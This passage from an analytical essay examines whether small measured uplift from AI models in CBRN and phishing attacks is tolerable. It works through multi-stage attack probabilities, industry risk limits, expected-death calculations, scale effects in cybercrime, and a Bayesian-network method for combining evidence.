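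Developers should use each comparison for a different purpose. The distance from the fixed baseline should determine whether the model has crossed the threshold. The comparison with the previous model can show how fast capabilities are rising, and the comparison with rival models can show how much harm a delay would prevent. This approach is consistent with the rule on small gains and only requires the developer to add those gains up.

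### Small gains at every stage

An attack may have to succeed at several stages, such as planning, obtaining materials and carrying out the technical work. If there are five independent stages, each with an 80% chance of success, the whole attack has a 0.8^5, or 33%, chance of success. If a model raises the chance at each stage to 90%, the overall chance rises to 0.9^5, or 59%. A gain of 10 percentage points at each stage therefore produces a gain of 26 points overall.

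The limits proposed by Raman and colleagues apply to "any relevant CBRN attack stage". A developer that tests each stage separately would find five gains of 10 points, none of which breaches the 25-point limit. To keep the overall gain below 25 points in this example, it would have to limit the gain at each stage to about 9.6 points.

With 60 volunteers per group, a pass-fail study of one stage has only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant difference between success rates of 80% and 90%. To detect that difference reliably, the developer would need about 200 people per group for each stage. A study in which volunteers had to complete all five stages would be more relevant and would need only about 52 per group, because the gain to detect would be 26 points rather than 10.

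Independence means that attackers who succeed at one stage are no more or less likely than anyone else to succeed at the next. Real attackers are unlikely to fit that assumption, because someone good at one kind of laboratory work is often good at another. In the extreme case, the same people succeed at every stage and everyone else fails at the first. The overall chance of success then rises only from 80% to 90%, a gain of 10 points rather than the 26 points expected under independence.

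For a harder attack, the same dependence makes the overall gain larger. If a model raises each stage from 30% to 40% and the stages are independent, the overall chance rises from 0.2% to 1.0%, a gain of less than 1 percentage point. If the same people succeed at every stage, the overall chance rises from 30% to 40%. An evaluator who multiplies results from separate groups of volunteers can be badly wrong in either direction. If the stages are not independent, multiplying is valid only if each figure is the success rate among people who passed all the earlier stages.

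A 10-point gain also deserves much more attention when it comes at the stage where most attackers fail. If an attack has four stages with a 90% chance of success each and one with a 20% chance, its overall chance is 13%. Making the four easy stages certain would raise this to 20%. Raising only the hard stage, from 20% to 30%, would have almost the same effect.

Leads on separate tasks do not necessarily multiply into a large overall gain. In the 2025 laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the group with AI was ahead on four of the five tasks, but none of these leads was statistically significant. The group did no better at completing the three central tasks.

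Developers cannot run a full attack as a test, so they have to combine a safe imitation of the work with a calculation. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that Murray and others proposed, in which analysts choose a few representative scenarios and divide each into a sequence of events. The analysts estimate how likely each event is without AI, use benchmarks and other indicators to estimate how much an AI model changes that likelihood, and combine the results. Researchers have used this method to build nine models of cyber risk. Ziosi and colleagues consider the field as a whole immature, and they list combining evidence from benchmarks, uplift studies and real incidents as an unsolved problem.

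An attacker may also use different models for different stages. Raman and colleagues cite a finding that a group of open models working together outperformed single models specially trained for various tasks. An end-to-end test should therefore give volunteers the other tools an attacker could easily get.

These calculations show that a limit for each stage is not enough. A small gain at one stage can still be tolerable, provided the developer also estimates the gain for the whole attack and compares that with its threshold.

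### Two points and 2,000 deaths

The size of a gain does not determine how many people an attack would kill. Imagine that one group a year attempts an attack that would kill 100,000 people if it succeeded. A model that raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points adds 0.02 × 100,000 = 2,000 expected deaths a year. In most years nobody would die, but there would be one more successful attack about every 50 years.

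Other industries set limits far below that. Koessler and colleagues give several examples.

| Activity | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| UK nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 a year; acceptable at 1 in a million |
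| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion a year; acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

In the invented example, the model adds a 1-in-50 chance each year of an event that kills 100,000 people. The British transport limit treats a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 1,000 as unacceptable, so the added risk is 200 times as likely and would kill 100 times as many. The comparison is rough because the official limits cover accidents, not deliberate attacks, but a 2-percentage-point increase would be acceptable only under a very different view of risk.

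The limits also differ from one another. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the British figures are 100,000 times as lenient as the Swiss ones. No formula produces a correct level. Regulators have set limits by looking at the risks people accept in everyday life, copying other industries, or trying to weigh costs and benefits. Copying seems to be the most common method, according to Koessler and colleagues.

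Many industries require operators to make any risk between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" as low as reasonably practicable, which means reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they were worth. Like the Berkeley rule's treatment of small gains, this requirement lets the activity continue but obliges the operator to act. It is more demanding than the Berkeley rule because the operator must keep reducing the risk, not only investigate it.

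### From acceptable risk to a test score

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. A company would first state how likely and how severe a harm it is willing to accept. It would then build a risk model, which maps the routes from a capability to that harm, and use it to find the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit.

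This has clear advantages over choosing 25 points just because a study can detect a gain of that size. The limit would depend on the harm, so a model that could help kill 100,000 people would face a stricter limit than one that could help kill ten. Companies could use the same unit for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and could add up risks of different kinds. Koessler and colleagues report that US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast, then later replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. AI developers mostly judge each kind of risk separately, and Ziosi and colleagues report that rules for judging the total are often missing or implicit. Several tolerable risks could therefore add up to an intolerable one without breaching any policy.

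A limit on expected deaths is hard to convert into a limit on a model's score on a planning test. Suppose a regulator accepts at most 10 additional expected deaths a year from the attack described above. If there is one attempt a year and a successful attack would kill 100,000 people, a model may raise the chance of success by no more than 10 / 100,000, or 0.01 percentage points. If experts believe that a 10-point gain on the test raises the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, the limit is a 1-point gain. If they believe that it raises the chance by only 0.001 percentage points, the limit is a 100-point gain, which no model could exceed. Nobody has the data to tell which belief is closer to the truth.

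Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable risk estimates the main weakness of their own proposal. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody understands well why AI systems fail. Companies know what their models can do, but governments hold the intelligence about who might misuse them. Even estimates for older dangers vary widely. Raman and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated that a laboratory accident could cause a global pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years. Other experts strongly disputed its assumptions.

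A company could also exploit the uncertainty to produce a convenient estimate that looks scientific. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to ask a different assessor about each stage of an attack. Separate assessors are harder to influence, but each sees only a small increase, so somebody still has to combine their answers and allow for the links between stages.

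For these reasons they recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. That is sensible, but an estimate can be wrong by a factor of 100 and still show that a limit is far too high. With one attempt a year, a limit that let an attacker's chance of success rise by 25 percentage points would permit 25,000 additional expected deaths a year. If attempts were a hundred times rarer, it would still permit 250 a year.

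Considering likelihood can also loosen a threshold. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and paid less attention to how likely the catastrophe was. They thought this could make capability thresholds too strict. If the attack in the example came once a century rather than once a year, 2 extra points would mean 20 expected deaths a year instead of 2,000.

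The severity argument limits where the Berkeley rule applies. Under the rule, the intolerable level lies above the detectable one, but for an attacker's chance of success in an attack that could kill 100,000 people, it lies below. To detect a rise of 0.01 percentage points from a baseline of 2%, a trial would need about 31 million people per group. Any gain that a real trial could detect would be far above the intolerable level, so "anything detectable" would be a reasonable threshold for the chance of success, and perhaps a lenient one.

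But trials measure test scores and success at harmless tasks, not the chance that a real attack succeeds. The rule is reasonable for such scores as long as they are only weakly linked to that chance. If researchers showed that each point on a test reliably added a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a mass-casualty attack, a 4-point gain would be intolerable.

### A small gain for a million users

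The harm from a gain also depends on how many people use it. Suppose each criminal makes 100 attempts a year. A model that raises the success rate of 20 experts by 50 percentage points would add 1,000 successful crimes a year, while one that raises the success rate of 100,000 ordinary fraudsters by 1 percentage point would add 100,000.

This matters most for cybercrime, because attempts are cheap and criminals can repeat them automatically. Jackson and colleagues' case study is phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to get people to reveal passwords or open harmful files. They cite a 2024 experiment by Heiding and others in which a fully automated AI system got 54% of recipients to click on a link. Messages by human experts did about as well, while ordinary phishing messages got 12%.

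The uplift in that experiment was roughly zero compared with human experts and 42 points compared with ordinary phishing. Neither figure measures the main change, which is that anyone with such a system can send expert-quality messages to far more people than an expert has time to write to. A test that compared the quality of AI and expert messages could show no gain even while the system made large-scale crime much easier.

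The number of attacks can also rise while the success rate stays the same. An industry group counted about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. If the success rate had not changed, the number of victims would have roughly quadrupled. These figures do not show how much of the increase AI caused, and Jackson and colleagues warn that industry reports may overstate threats to increase demand for security products.

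A limit on the gain per attempt therefore can't cap the total harm, just as aviation's limit on failures per flight-hour doesn't cap the total number of failures. One failure in a billion flight-hours means one every ten years if airlines fly 100 million hours a year, and one every year if they fly a billion. Some AI companies have tried to measure efficiency instead. Magic set a threshold at a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks. An early version of OpenAI's framework proposed a threshold at a doubling of operators' productivity on important cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why. Either threshold would still allow a considerable increase in crime if enough people used the model.

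Laws that apply only when a single incident causes enough damage, such as California's SB 53 with its $1 billion threshold, also don't cover this kind of harm. The FBI recorded 193,407 complaints about phishing and related deception in 2024, with reported losses of a little over $70 million, or about $360 per complaint. The full cost is probably higher, because phishing often leads to other crimes such as ransomware attacks. But even if AI multiplied the reported losses by 20, the $1.4 billion total would be spread across millions of small thefts, each far below the threshold.

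Raman and colleagues want thresholds to address "compounding harms from small-scale or less severe risks", and they list a model's reach, such as whether at least 10,000 business users will have access to it, among the factors that affect likelihood. However, their numerical limits for weapons do not account for the number of users.

Wide access to a small gain may leave the balance between attackers and defenders unchanged or even improve it, because defenders use the same models to filter messages and repair software. A developer that hosts its own model can also monitor how people use it and restrict access when abuse rises. It is therefore more reasonable to tolerate a small gain in cyber capability at first and respond to what happens. That approach is not possible with a mass-casualty attack or a model with open weights.

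### Combining the evidence with a Bayesian network

A developer needs to know more than a model's test scores to judge a small gain that many people may use. Jackson and colleagues propose combining the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each "node" is an uncertain fact and arrows show which facts affect the probability of others. A node with no arrows leading into it has a single set of probabilities, and every other node has a table of probabilities that depend on the nodes pointing to it.

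In a very small invented example, the network's final node is whether annual losses from phishing exceed a regulator's limit. This is affected by whether a new model can write expert-quality messages and whether criminals use the model widely.

| Expert-quality messages? | Wide criminal use? | Chance that losses exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 40% |
| Yes | No | 10% |
| No | Yes | 10% |
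| No | No | 5% |

Before any testing, experts give a 30% chance that the model can write such messages and a 50% chance that criminals will use it widely. Weighting the four rows by their probabilities gives a 13% chance that losses will exceed the limit.

The developer then runs a test passed by 80% of models with the ability and 20% of those without it. The new model passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it has the ability rises from 30% to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or 63%, and the chance of excessive losses rises to 19%. Later, investigators find criminals discussing the model on many forums, and the experts raise their estimate of the probability of wide use to 90%. The chance of excessive losses is now 27%, 8 points higher than after the test, although the model's abilities have not changed.

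A real network would have many more nodes, including ones for the quality of spam filters and how well the model can personalise a message. Jackson and colleagues would fill them in using benchmark results, red-teaming, reports on criminals' methods and expert judgement. Where data are scarce, analysts can treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a sample, and assume a larger sample if the expert is more confident. Real data then gradually outweigh the estimate. Analysts already use such networks in other fields with few accidents to study, like shipping and chemical plants.

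For small gains, the most useful feature is sensitivity analysis, in which the developer changes one node at a time and sees how much the final probability moves. The developer can then see whether a slight improvement in personalising messages matters more than a large one in writing malicious code, and decide which small gains to investigate first.

However, the estimate is only as reliable as the numbers in the tables. If the 40% in the first row should have been 20%, the final estimate in the example falls from 27% to about 16%, and a developer under commercial pressure could easily argue for the lower number. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data are often missing, that experts disagree, and that nobody has an objective set of cases for checking a network about intolerable AI risk. Networks also often treat a partial success as either a success or a failure, and they become outdated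 unless somebody maintains them. A network can't establish whether 27% is too high, but building one forces the developer to state its assumptions, so a critic can dispute the 40% directly instead of arguing about whether a gain is "meaningful".

### What would defeat the rule?

None of the four objections shows that a gain is intolerable merely because a test detected it. A critic would need evidence that even the smallest detectable rise in a test score raises expected harm by an unacceptable amount. No such evidence exists for the tests developers now use, though its absence is not evidence that the link between scores and harm is weak.

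Small gains can accumulate over releases and multiply across the stages of an attack. To account for this, a developer only needs to compare each release with a fixed baseline and estimate the gains' combined effect on the whole attack. The developer can do both and still treat a single 4-point gain as a reason to investigate.

Severity and scale limit where the rule applies. It suits test scores that are only loosely connected to real harm, but not estimates of the chance that a mass-casualty attack succeeds, where the tolerable increase may be thousands of times smaller than the smallest detectable one. For crimes that people can commit cheaply and often, a developer should apply the rule to the expected total harm, because the total can become intolerable even if the gain per attempt is small or zero.
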